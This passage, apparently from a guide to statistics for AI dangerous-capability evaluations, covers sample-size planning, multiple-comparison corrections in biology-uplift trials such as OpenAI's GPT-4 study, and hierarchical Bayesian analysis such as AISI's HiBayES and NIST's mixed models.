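Power is the better basis when the result will trigger a specific decision. For example, a developer might commit to repeating all its dangerous-capability tests if a new model's success rate is at least 10 points above its predecessor's. Choosing the sample size by power limits the chance that the developer misses such a rise and skips the tests.

The developer might instead want to claim that the new model is not much more capable and so needs no further tests. The upper end of the interval for the difference then has to be below the limit, here 10 points, as when ruling out a capability. If both models have a true rate of 50%, about 310 tasks per model give an 80% chance of showing this with a one-sided 5% error rate.

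Precision is the better basis when the estimate feeds into a risk model. If analysts expect 1,000 attacks a year and multiply that number by the success rate, an uncertainty of 5 percentage points becomes an uncertainty of 50 successful attacks. No single difference between models matters more than any other in this calculation. Precision is also the better basis for a published benchmark whose readers will apply different thresholds. *Power to Detect What?*, a guide to sample sizes in psychology, discusses precision analysis as an alternative to power analysis.

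For rare events, evaluators should set the half-width in proportion to the rate. If a model succeeds 2% of the time, an interval of ±5 points is too wide to be of much use. Narrowing it to ±0.5 points would take about 3,000 attempts.

### Objections to both methods

A common objection to power calculations is that researchers can choose an effect size to fit the sample they already planned. Evaluators whose budget covers 200 tasks per model can look up the detectable difference, 14 points, and claim that this was the difference they cared about. To prevent this, the plan should justify the chosen difference with a reason that doesn't depend on the budget.

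A small pilot can't supply that reason because it doesn't show which difference matters. It only estimates the difference between the models, and does so imprecisely. With 30 tasks per model, the confidence interval's half-width is about 25 points. A pilot is more useful for estimating variances and disagreement rates, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises adding a margin for the pilot's uncertainty.

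Standard sample sizes from other studies aren't a safe substitute. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) originally recommended fixed numbers of repeated runs for studying which brands models suggest, but Żatuchin withdrew those numbers after discovering that they came from synthetic data. In the real data, the reliability of five runs, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.96 for one set of questions and 0.27 for another. The revised method uses a pilot study to set the number of runs.

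Power calculations also lose their value if researchers make them after the test using the observed difference, because they then only restate the significance test. A difference that just reaches the 5% level always has an "achieved power" of about 50%, and a more significant one always has more. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an achieved power above 99% for a difference of 12.8 points, but the tiny p-value already implied that. The paper also reports that 200 trials per group give 80% power to detect a difference between roughly 50% and 64%. This calculation is more informative, and it is valid even after the test because it depends on the sample size and not on the result.

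Planning for precision has a different weakness, because even a narrow interval can include the decision threshold. Suppose evaluators plan for ±5 points, run 385 tasks and get a score of 52%. The interval runs from 47% to 57%, so it doesn't settle whether the model is above a 50% threshold. Evaluators who need to make that decision should calculate how often their test would settle it at plausible success rates, which is a power calculation. They also need a reason for choosing ±5 points, since a half-width can be as arbitrary as an invented effect size.

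### When the budget sets the sample size

Evaluators often run as many trials as their resources allow. Lakens's *Sample Size Justification* lists limited resources as one possible justification for a sample size, alongside power, accuracy and testing the entire population. The last applies when evaluators run every question in a benchmark and draw conclusions only about those questions.

When a budget limits the size of a test, evaluators should calculate in advance which differences the test will be too small to detect reliably. At AISI's estimate of $85 per network attack, 60 independent attacks with each of two models would cost about $10,200. With success rates near 50%, an unpaired test of that size has 80% power only for differences of at least 26 points. Detecting a 10-point difference with the same power would take 390 attacks per model and cost about $66,000. If a 10-point rise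 would matter to the developer, evaluators should state in the plan that the smaller test can't rule it out.

*The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a plan for evaluating machine translation for Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, specifies before any testing which results can support rankings. Rankings may be based on all 180 hidden test items, but not on the groups of about nine items that each test one feature of the language. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a study of how stored memories change between language models, reports after testing how small a difference its sample could detect. One comparison found a non-significant difference of 0.009, but its 172 cases could reliably detect only differences of about 0.033 or more. The paper treats this result as inconclusive and estimates that detecting a difference that small would take 10 to 15 times as many cases.

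## Two biology trials: a planned sample size and a correction for many comparisons

Researchers who use a power calculation to choose a sample size have to guess the success rates before they have data. In the largest public trial of AI help for laboratory novices, the guess was about three times too high for one group and eight times too high for the other. An earlier study by OpenAI compared its groups on so many measures that the correction for multiple tests determined whether the main result counted as significant.

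### A trial planned for a 19% success rate

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete five tasks. Together the tasks resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

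The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks: cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production. The team registered the trial before it began and the detailed analysis plan later, before anyone analysing the data knew who had used the models. Because so few people had succeeded, they used that plan to replace the registered test, which relies on a normal approximation, with Fisher's exact test. After the trial ended, they made the success criterion for virus production less strict. Since the group labels were still hidden, they could not have chosen either change to favour one group.

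The main analysis included everyone who was randomised and counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures, so it estimates the effect of offering people the models, whether or not they persist. A supporting analysis included only the 128 who met the attendance rule. It comes closer to the effect on people who persist, but the two randomised groups may no longer be comparable, because people don't drop out at random.

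To set the sample size, Hong and colleagues used success rates from pilot simulations.

| Task | Internet only: assumed | Observed | With models: assumed | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The assumed rates for all three tasks differ by 21.6 percentage points. With a one-sided 5% test and 90% power, detecting that difference takes about 75 people per group. A separate panel of experts and experienced forecasters was less optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%. At those rates, 90% power would have required about 118 people per group, and 75 per group would have given about 75% power.

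An outcome that requires several successes is especially sensitive to errors in the assumed success rates. If three tasks are independent and each true rate is half the assumed one, the combined rate is an eighth of the expected rate. The combined rate in this trial fell less than that because the same few people tended to succeed at every task. Five people in the internet group completed the sequence, but fewer than two would have if success at cloning had been unrelated to success at virus production.

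### Why nine successes settle so little

Four people with models and five without completed the core sequence. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, and the one-sided p-value is 0.76. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the models if they make no difference.)

There were only nine successes in total, so Fisher's test would have reached significance only if eight of them had been in the model group. The success rate would then have been about 10% with models and 1% without, an eightfold difference. The next table gives the number of people per group needed to detect a doubling of the success rate.

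| Success rates to tell apart | Two-sided 5% test, 80% power | One-sided 5% test, 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 82 | 89 |
| 10% and 20% | 199 | 217 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 | 474 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,320 | about 2,530 |

The right-hand column uses the trial's own error rates. If models had truly doubled the success rate from 5% to 10%, this trial would have had only about a 20% chance of detecting the increase.

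Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was underpowered. They calculate that, at the internet group's observed success rate, it had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. With the exact test they used, the power is closer to 23%. Their calculation is legitimate even though they made it after the trial, because it uses a hypothetical effect rather than the observed one.

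They suggest larger pilot studies, or more time for participants to finish. Researchers can also plan to check the combined success rate partway through, without looking at the group labels, and recruit more people if it is too low. Recruiting more would have been hard here, because all 153 participants started together and a second round would have meant another eight weeks in the laboratory. Choosing an easier outcome, such as keeping cells alive instead of producing a virus, also raises the power, but it changes the estimand.

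### What the trial rules out

The 95% interval for the difference in completion runs from 9.9 points lower with models to 6.9 points higher. The 21.6-point rise assumed in the power calculation is far outside that interval, so the trial provides evidence against an effect that large, at least for these models and users.

It can also exclude a large relative effect. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that such studies be planned around the smallest increase that would matter for safety, and give a fivefold increase as an example. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 33% with the 95% power they recommend would take about 50 people per group. The interval from this trial ends at 2.62, well below five. Whether the trial was too small therefore depends on the increase that decision-makers worry about, and many would worry about a doubling, which the interval does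 not exclude. The trial was registered to test whether models improve success, with no margin for showing that any improvement is small, so these exclusions are readings of the interval and not conclusions the trial was planned to support.

The conclusions apply to novices with four hours of training in using language models. Much newer models are now available, and more experienced users might get more help from them. Participants received the materials and a working laboratory, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

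### Planned and post-hoc evidence from the same trial

The plan included a separate test for each of the other outcomes. Among everyone randomised, none was significant.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53 of 77 | 42 of 76 | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 12 of 77 | 14 of 76 | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.75 |
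| Virus production | 14 of 77 | 9 of 76 | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.19 |
| RNA measurement | 8 of 77 | 5 of 76 | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.29 |

Cell culture is the best candidate for a real effect. Among participants who met the attendance rule, its p-value was 0.025, and people with models succeeded about six days earlier (p = 0.02). Hong and colleagues conclude in their discussion that the models improved cell culture, but the evidence is weaker than that because they made no correction across the four tasks. They argue that each task measures a distinct skill. Even so, if the models had no effect on any of them, four independent tests would produce at least one false finding 19% of the time.

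After the trial, the team fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks. It estimates each task's effect partly from the others and allows for differences in skill between participants. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated success rate was 1.42 times as high with AI models, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI models help. A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, if the statistical model and its prior assumptions are right. For the core sequence, the ratio was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI models, that ratio would mean 87 successes per 1,000 novices instead of 66, with an interval from about 46 to 155.

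This post-hoc analysis is more credible than a search for a significant result because the researchers chose among four models by how well each predicted held-out data, the alternatives gave similar pooled estimates, and the code is public. But they ran it because the planned analysis had so little power. It also concerns a broader question, about a typical task, meaning an average over a population of tasks from which the trial sampled only five.

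Another post-hoc analysis divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of them, more people completed the step in the model group than in the other group. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, and the same people attempted all the tasks. A separate analysis of how far each person got estimated an 81% to 96% probability that models help, depending on the task.

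The trial's main conclusion should rest on the planned result, which shows that any effect on completing the sequence was much smaller than assumed in the design. The post-hoc results are better used for choosing the effect size and outcomes for the next trial. They lean towards a modest benefit, and anyone who has to make a decision before that trial can reasonably consider them.

### OpenAI's study and its 50 comparisons

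Two years before Hong and colleagues published their trial, a smaller study led to a public argument about statistics. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a test with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each cohort had GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet, making four groups of 25. The experts with GPT-4 used a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. Everyone answered written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, and nobody did laboratory work.

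OpenAI measured accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and self-rated difficulty. With GPT-4, accuracy on a 10-point scale rose by an average of 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. Completeness rose by 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" and that none of the differences was statistically significant.

It tested each of five measures on each of five tasks in both cohorts, which makes 50 comparisons. If no real effects exist and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding among m tests at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^m. That is 64% for 20 tests and 92% for 50.

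OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction. If it covered all 50 comparisons, a result needed a p-value below 0.001 (0.05 divided by 50) to count as significant. The correction works even if the tests are related, because the chance that at least one gives a false positive can't exceed the sum of their separate chances.

The Holm correction gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer effects. Researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest, compare the smallest with 5%/m, the next with 5%/(m − 1), and so on, and stop at the first one that is too large. Suppose five tests give these p-values:

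| p-value | Below 0.05 (no correction) | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.01 | Significant under both |
| 0.011 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.0125 | Significant under Holm only |
| 0.020 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.0167 | Significant under neither |
| 0.040 | Yes | 0.01 | Not reached | Significant under neither |
| 0.300 | No | 0.01 | Not reached | Significant under neither |

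The cell-culture result of Hong and colleagues would still not have been significant under the Holm correction. With four tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0125, and theirs was 0.025 even in the more favourable analysis.

A stricter significance threshold reduces power unless the sample grows. With 25 people per group, a one-sided test at the 0.05 threshold has 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. At a threshold of 0.001, the difference would have to be about 1.1 standard deviations for the same power. Detecting a difference of 0.7 with 80% power at that threshold would take about 63 people per group.

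### Whether the correction hid an effect

In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only comparison tested. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that this was the comparison that mattered. In his view, the Bonferroni correction is meant for researchers who try many comparisons without a prior hypothesis, whereas this study's purpose was to find out whether a language model makes people more accurate. He thought OpenAI had probably made an honest mistake, but one that understated the risk. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also saw the correction as the core of the dispute and judged that neither this study nor a similar one by RAND was conclusive.

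The case for the correction is that OpenAI reported five measures and named none of them as primary. An analysis plan is meant to prevent someone from picking total accuracy as the primary measure after learning that it passes. The footnote also doesn't give the p-value, so readers can't tell whether the result would still be significant under a milder correction, such as one for the five measures alone.

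Marcus's supporting arguments are weaker than his main one. He points out that accuracy was higher among experts with GPT-4 on all five tasks, which would happen by chance only 1 time in 32. That figure assumes five independent results, but the same 50 experts did every task, and random assignment could have put slightly better experts in the GPT-4 group, raising all five scores. He also notes that four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the score of concern on one task, compared with one of 25 without it. A gap at least that large in the same direction would occur 17% of the time if GPT-4 made no difference, and he picked this comparison from several.

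On the main point, Marcus is right that a correction across 50 comparisons doesn't suit a study with one central question. The correction protects against claiming that GPT-4 helps with some measure on some task when it helps with none. A single registered test of total accuracy would have avoided the argument, and Marcus called for a larger study with such a test.

Even a correctly chosen test would not have supported the words "at most", which require an upper limit on the effect. If the footnote refers to the experts' gain of 0.88 points, and the uncorrected result was only just significant, the 95% interval would extend to about 1.9 points on the 10-point scale, which some readers would not call mild. OpenAI cautioned that the study could detect only very large effects, and that its statistical methods guard against false alarms when missed dangers may do more harm. Some readers left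 out that caution, as in an online post titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*.

### Disagreement over how strict to be

In later guidance, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend lenient corrections, because strict ones can hide real risks, and ask researchers to report both raw and corrected p-values. When a result isn't significant, they recommend an equivalence test with limits fixed in advance.

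In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) set a stricter threshold. They want p-values below 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, because early false findings could set bad precedents in a young field. They accept looser thresholds for replications and for registered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. At the 0.005 threshold, a trial like that of Hong and colleagues would need about 820 people per group, instead of 474, to detect a rise from 5% to 10% with 90% power.

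Much of this disagreement disappears once researchers say which claim they want to make, because the null hypothesis determines whether a stricter significance threshold reduces false alarms or missed dangers. A threshold of 0.005 can therefore be reasonable for a developer who wants to declare a model safe but risky for an evaluator looking for early signs of harm.

### Claims about 20 capabilities

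The same reasoning determines which correction to use for a set of dangerous-capability tests. Suppose evaluators test 20 capabilities, each with a threshold success rate of 10%.

| Claim | Error to keep below 5% | Limit for each test |
|---|---|---|
| The model has at least one of the 20 capabilities | Reporting a capability when it has none | 0.25% |
| Every capability is below its threshold | Making this claim when at least one is not | 5% |
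| Twenty separate statements, each saying that one capability is below its threshold | Getting any of the statements wrong | 0.25% |

As in the earlier example with five capabilities, the second claim needs no correction, because a model with even one dangerous capability would still have to pass the test for it.

Requiring every test to pass lowers power. If a model is harmless in all 20 respects and each test has an 80% chance of showing it, 20 independent tests will all pass only about 1% of the time (0.8^20), so evaluators would almost always have to report that they couldn't support the claim. If the results are positively correlated, the chance is higher, but it can't exceed 80%.

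An 80% chance of passing all 20 independent tests requires 98.9% power in each. Evaluators could achieve this by running 116 attempts per capability and allowing up to six successes. A model with a true success rate of 2% on every capability would then pass all 20 tests about 83% of the time. At the $85 per attempt that AISI estimated for a network attack, the 2,320 attempts would cost about $197,000. The 61-attempt test described earlier, which allows two successes, has 88% power for one capability, but the same model would have only a 7% chance of passing all 20.

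Twenty separate statements need a correction. If the model were exactly at the threshold for every capability, uncorrected tests with a 5% error rate would produce one wrong statement on average, with a 64% chance of at least one. The Bonferroni correction slightly raises the number of attempts needed.

| Capabilities | Error rate for each test | Attempts per capability with no successes |
|---|---|---|
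| 1 | 5% | 29 |
| 5 | 1% | 44 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 57 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 73 |

The number of attempts needed grows slowly because each further failure multiplies the chance of missing a danger by 0.9. Making the limit twenty times stricter only about doubles the number. The Holm correction doesn't reduce the number of attempts needed if every capability has the same number of attempts and no successes, because all the p-values are then equal and the first one still has to meet the Bonferroni limit.

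The larger problem is again the loss of statistical power. A model with a 2% success rate has a 56% chance of failing all of 29 attempts, but only a 32% chance of failing all of 57.

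## Hierarchical Bayesian models: the UK institute's HiBayES and NIST's analysis of 22 models

The corrections described so far treat each task or capability as a separate test. Evaluators can instead analyse all the tasks together with a hierarchical model (also called a multilevel or mixed model), which estimates each task's success rate partly from its own results and partly from results on similar tasks. This is most useful when they can run only a few attempts per task. But the conclusions then depend on how the evaluators assume the tasks are related and, in the Bayesian version, on what they assume about the success rate before the test.

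### A model with two effects

Suppose several AI models attempt the same tasks, and p is the probability that AI model i succeeds in one attempt at task j. A simple hierarchical model is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a_i + b_j, with b_j from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

The left side is the log-odds of success. It is 0 when p is 50% and can take any value, so adding effects never gives a probability below 0 or above 1. The model effect a_i describes how capable the AI model is, and the task effect b_j describes how easy the task is. An AI model with an effect of −1 succeeds 27% of the time on an average task, 73% on an easy task with an effect of +2, and 5% on a hard task with an effect of −2.

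The model is hierarchical because the task effects share a distribution, whose σ evaluators estimate from the data. The larger σ is, the more the tasks differ and the less evaluators can learn about one task from results on the others, so they have to rely more on each task's own results.

Psychologists use a similar model, the Rasch model, to separate people's ability from the difficulty of test questions. Buran and Čadek use a Bayesian version for AI agents in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*. Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes mixed models as standard for grouped data and useful in defence testing, where a system may perform better on some days than on others.

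### Partial pooling with few attempts

Partial pooling is easiest to calculate with the beta distribution. Suppose success rates on a family of tasks follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 4, which has a mean of 20%. The pooled estimate for a task is then (1 + successes) / (5 + attempts).

| Task | Result | Estimate from the task alone | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 2 | 0% | 14% |
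| B | 2 of 2 | 100% | 43% |
| C | 0 of 20 | 0% | 4% |
| D | 6 of 20 | 30% | 28% |

Tasks A and C have the same observed rate, but A's two failures are weak evidence, so its estimate stays near the family average. Statisticians call this movement towards the average *shrinkage*.

The sum of the two parameters, here 5, determines the strength of the shrinkage and corresponds to an intraclass correlation of 1/(5 + 1), or 0.17. At the median correlation of 0.74 that Zhou and colleagues found on programming problems, the sum would be 0.35. With five attempts, a task's own results would then get 93% of the weight. Pooling therefore changes little when an AI model passes some tasks every time and fails the others every time.

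Pooling can also hide the most important result. It lowers the estimate for task B from 100% to 43%, which is reasonable if evaluators had no reason beforehand to expect B to differ. But if B is the only network with a certain kind of flaw, the AI model may in fact succeed there every time. Evaluators should include such known differences as separate effects in the statistical model, and report the raw counts alongside the pooled estimates.

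### The three HiBayES examples

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents AISI's framework and software for hierarchical Bayesian analysis. In a Bayesian analysis, evaluators start with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values before the test, and update it with the results to get a posterior. HiBayES uses generalized linear models, which add up effects as in the formula above and can handle pass/fail results, counts or continuous scores. The effects can be nested, for example with attempts inside questions and questions inside subjects.

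The first example concerns Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES put its success rate at 47% for coding (95% interval 44–49%) and 84% for reasoning (83–85%). Luettgau and colleagues criticise conventional methods on three grounds, and none of the criticisms is very strong:

- They say the plain average over all questions, about 78%, overstates overall performance, and they prefer the HiBayES figure, which is midway between the two subjects. But these are two estimands, the average question and the average subject, and anyone can get the second by averaging the two scores.
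- They say conventional error bars are too narrow, but they compare a single standard error with a 95% interval. An ordinary 95% interval for coding runs from 44% to 50%, almost the same as theirs.
- They say a t-test requires equal numbers of questions in both subjects. That is true of the paired test they chose, but an unpaired comparison has no such requirement.

The second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. HiBayES and ordinary t-tests both found that GPT-4o scored higher on the same two, a coding test (47–53% against 34–40%) and a reading test (80–83% against 75–78%). The choice of method hardly matters when each benchmark has hundreds or thousands of questions.

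Luettgau and colleagues add that HiBayES needs no correction for multiple comparisons because it estimates everything in one model. Shrinkage makes extreme results less common, by an amount that depends on the priors, but it doesn't guarantee a 5% limit on false findings. Evaluators who need that limit have to check it separately.

The third example is closest to a dangerous-capability test. Four AI models attempted each of the 165 tasks in GAIA, an agent benchmark, about ten times, two of them at several levels of reasoning effort. On most tasks, the models either always succeeded or always failed. A beta-binomial model predicted these results better than a binomial one. Buran and Čadek independently found the same on a maths test and an agent benchmark. In their data, the ranking of agents hardly changed, but standard methods substantially understated the uncertainty.

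More reasoning effort helped o3-mini on tasks of every difficulty, but helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks. Luettgau and colleagues also take the fact that their full model fit better than a null model as evidence that reasoning effort matters, but this evidence is less clear because the null model lacked both the reasoning effect and the beta-binomial part.

The HiBayES paper claims that the method gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. Its GAIA example has about ten attempts per task and setting, but 11,650 in total, and nobody knows the true success rates. The example shows that pooling can make use of sparse results within a large data set, but not that an evaluation with 20 attempts in total gives a reliable answer.

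One of their decision rules is unsafe for capability tests. If one AI model's 95% interval lies inside another's, they conclude that the two perform equally well. Suppose one model succeeds in 5 of 10 attempts and another in 300 of 500. With flat priors, the intervals run from 23% to 77% and from 56% to 64%, so they would call the two equivalent, although the first model's true success rate could be 30%. Making fewer attempts with one model widens its interval, which makes it more likely to contain the other's. A sound equivalence test needs a margin fixed in advance and the posterior distribution of the difference between the models' success rates.

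### How well pooling works with sparse data

Ordinary bootstrap intervals, like those based on the normal distribution, are unreliable in small samples. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), bootstrap intervals contained the true value 63% of the time with 15 pass/fail results and 89% of the time with 100. On data from real evaluations, the figures were 83% and 96%.

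*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, compares hierarchical Bayesian models with three other methods: naive intervals, a bootstrap that resamples single items, and the cluster bootstrap. The methods that ignored the hierarchy gave biased estimates, which could make two AI models look different when they weren't. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the hierarchy, but on the agent benchmark its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. The Bayesian estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

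Stable estimates can still be wrong. Dividing every estimated effect by four would make the results four times as stable, but they would understate real effects by 75%. A prior centred on zero similarly shrinks estimates towards zero when data are scarce. The paper reports lower bias for the Bayesian models on question-answer benchmarks, but only greater stability on the agent benchmark. The developers of HiBayES probably made the comparison themselves, since the paper uses their software and the programme for ICML's *Statistical Frameworks for Uncertainty in Agentic Systems* (2026) lists the five HiBayES researchers as contributors.

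In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) ran a more direct check. They used five of the 80 attempts recorded for each task to predict results over 60 attempts. Their model describes the tasks' success rates with a mixture of up to four beta distributions. They averaged the errors for two measures: the chance that all 60 attempts succeed and the average of pass@k for k from 1 to 60.

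| Data set | Tasks | Error using each task's observed rate | Error with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths, first collection | 30 | 12.9 points | 4.8 points |
| Competition maths, second collection | 30–53 | 14.8 points | 6.6 points |
| Graduate-level questions | 3,600 | 13.7 points | 1.4 points |

Pooling helped only when evaluators were predicting results for more attempts than they had made. When evaluators had at least k attempts per task, the standard unbiased estimators were more accurate on all three data sets, and Tironi and colleagues recommend using them.

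The intervals were still 25 to 30 points wide for a benchmark with 30 maths problems and five attempts at each, because pooling can't make up for having few tasks. They contained the 80-attempt result for all 20 AI models, but this check is easy to pass because the intervals allow for a different choice of problems and the 80-attempt results came from the same 30.

### NIST's mixed models

Tironi and colleagues fitted their model by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the data most probable, so they needed no prior for those parameters. The generalized linear mixed models in NIST AI 800-3 (February 2026) need not be Bayesian either. Keller and colleagues applied them to 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages).

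NIST shows three sets of intervals for accuracy on questions similar to those in GPQA-Diamond, rather than on the fixed benchmark. The intervals from a simple average of question scores were the widest. Repeating each question narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further. The accuracy estimates were similar under all three methods.

The mixed model's extra precision comes from extra assumptions. The simple model above assumes that task effects follow a bell curve, that a task that is harder than average for one AI model is harder by the same amount, in log-odds, for all the others, and that attempts at the same task are independent once its difficulty is known. A simple average over randomly chosen tasks doesn't need the first two assumptions. In simulations, Keller and colleagues obtained correct estimates from well-specified mixed models, but GAIA's pattern of constant success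 or constant failure suggests that a bell curve can describe agent tasks poorly. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data.

Mixed models also show where the variation in scores comes from, which helps evaluators plan the next test. A group of AI models scored about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one about reading tables and one about logical fallacies. Their results varied more between repeated attempts at the same question on the fallacy part, and more from question to question on the table part. It is therefore more useful to repeat the fallacy questions and to add new table questions.

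The difficulty estimates for GPQA-Diamond were only weakly related to the question writers' labels. Evaluators who pool tasks because experts rated them equally hard may therefore be grouping tasks that differ considerably in difficulty for an AI model.

Other researchers use similar models without priors. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) compares AI models on yes/no questions about 200 scientific papers, with a random effect for each paper. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) gives each prompt a random effect, corrects the primary tests for multiple comparisons, and reports the exploratory tests separately. In its work applying such models to automated graders, AISI calls its Bayesian approach one option among several.

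### When the prior does the ruling out

Maximum likelihood fails when an AI model never succeeds, because lowering the estimated model effect always improves the fit to the data. A Bayesian analysis still gives an upper limit, but the limit may come mostly from the prior.

A beta prior on a single success rate has two parameters. Each success adds 1 to the first and each failure adds 1 to the second. A flat prior, Beta(1,1), treats all rates as equally likely. After ten failures it becomes Beta(1,11), and the one-sided 95% upper limit on the success rate is 24%. If evaluators start from Beta(1,19) instead, ten failures lead to Beta(1,29) and a limit of 10%. Starting from Beta(1,19) is equivalent to adding 18 unobserved failures to the flat prior.

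The next table includes a more sceptical prior, Beta(2,8), which has a mean of 20%. The evaluators clear an AI model once they are 95% sure that its success rate is below 10%.

| Prior | Upper limit after 10 failures | Probability that the rate is below 10% | Straight failures needed to clear | Chance that a model with a 10% rate is cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1), flat | 24% | 69% | 28 | 5% |
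| Beta(1,19), favourable | 10% | 95% | 10 | 35% |
| Beta(2,8), sceptical | 23% | 58% | 37 | 2% |

With the favourable prior, the evaluators were 86% sure before the first attempt, and they would clear more than a third of AI models exactly at the threshold.

Such models would be rare if the favourable prior correctly described the AI models that come up for testing. Only about 5% of the models that failed all ten attempts would then be above the threshold. Relying on this figure requires evidence that the prior is correct. The most obvious evidence is that earlier models failed, which is weak support when developers build each new model to be more capable than the last.

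Luettgau and colleagues answer the general objection to priors by arguing that evaluators state them openly, so others can criticise them. They also argue that a flat prior is often unreasonable, since evaluators usually know something about the task and about related AI models. They recommend using mildly informative priors and checking, before fitting, that these priors imply plausible results.

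Even a mild prior can be far from neutral. The prior for overall performance is a normal distribution on the log-odds, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Before any data, it puts 95% of its probability on success rates between 12% and 88%, and only 1.4% on rates below 10%. After 29 straight failures, enough for the conventional test to conclude that the rate is below 10%, evaluators with this prior would be only about 68% sure of that. The prior is very cautious when evaluators want to rule a capability out, but it would exaggerate a small capability when they want to rule one in.

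The prior on the spread between groups also matters when each group has few questions. In the first HiBayES example, Luettgau and colleagues gave the standard deviation between coding and reasoning a prior with most of its probability below 0.2 on the log-odds scale. The example had thousands of questions, so the prior had little effect. With only 20 questions per subject, and 9 right answers in one and 17 in the other, the same prior would shrink the gap from 40 percentage points to about 2.

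Evaluators can therefore use priors in a safety test if they take three precautions. They declare each prior and the evidence for it before the test. They repeat the analysis with a sceptical prior and clear the AI model only if both analyses support it. They also calculate how often the whole rule would clear a model at the threshold, as in the last column of the table. If that rate is at most 5%, the rule gives the same protection as a conventional test at the 5% level, whatever the prior.

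### What the plan fixes

A hierarchical analysis involves more choices than a count of successes, so the plan has to settle more in advance. For a network test with a 10% threshold, it might contain these commitments:

| Choice | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Model formula | The log-odds are the sum of a model effect, a task effect and an effect for the token budget |
| Priors | Exact distributions for the average success rate and the spread between tasks, with reasons |
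| Convergence checks | Numerical limits, and what happens if the analysis misses them |
| Model selection | Two candidates, binomial and beta-binomial, and one criterion for choosing between them |
| Sensitivity analyses | A sceptical prior, a wider spread between tasks, and the candidate that was not selected |
| Decision | Rule the capability out only if the probability of a rate below 10% is at least 95% in every analysis |

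Convergence checks are necessary because most hierarchical Bayesian models have no simple formula for the posterior. The software instead samples from it with chains of random draws, in which each draw depends on the previous one. HiBayES runs four chains by default and discards the first 2,000 draws of each as warm-up. If the chains settle on different values, the results are unusable. The Gelman–Rubin statistic compares the chains and should be close to 1. There should also be almost no divergences, which are warnings that the software failed to follow the shape of the posterior.

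HiBayES selects models using WAIC, an estimate of how well a statistical model would predict new data, with a penalty for flexibility. Tironi and colleagues use a similar criterion, BIC. They compute their intervals as if the selected model had been the only candidate, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty about that choice. The table above therefore also requires the result from the rejected candidate.

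The documentation for UK AISI's *HiBayES* advises researchers to explore their data and propose candidate statistical models before using the software. For a confirmatory test, evaluators can explore pilot attempts or results from earlier AI models.

### Choosing a sample size by simulation

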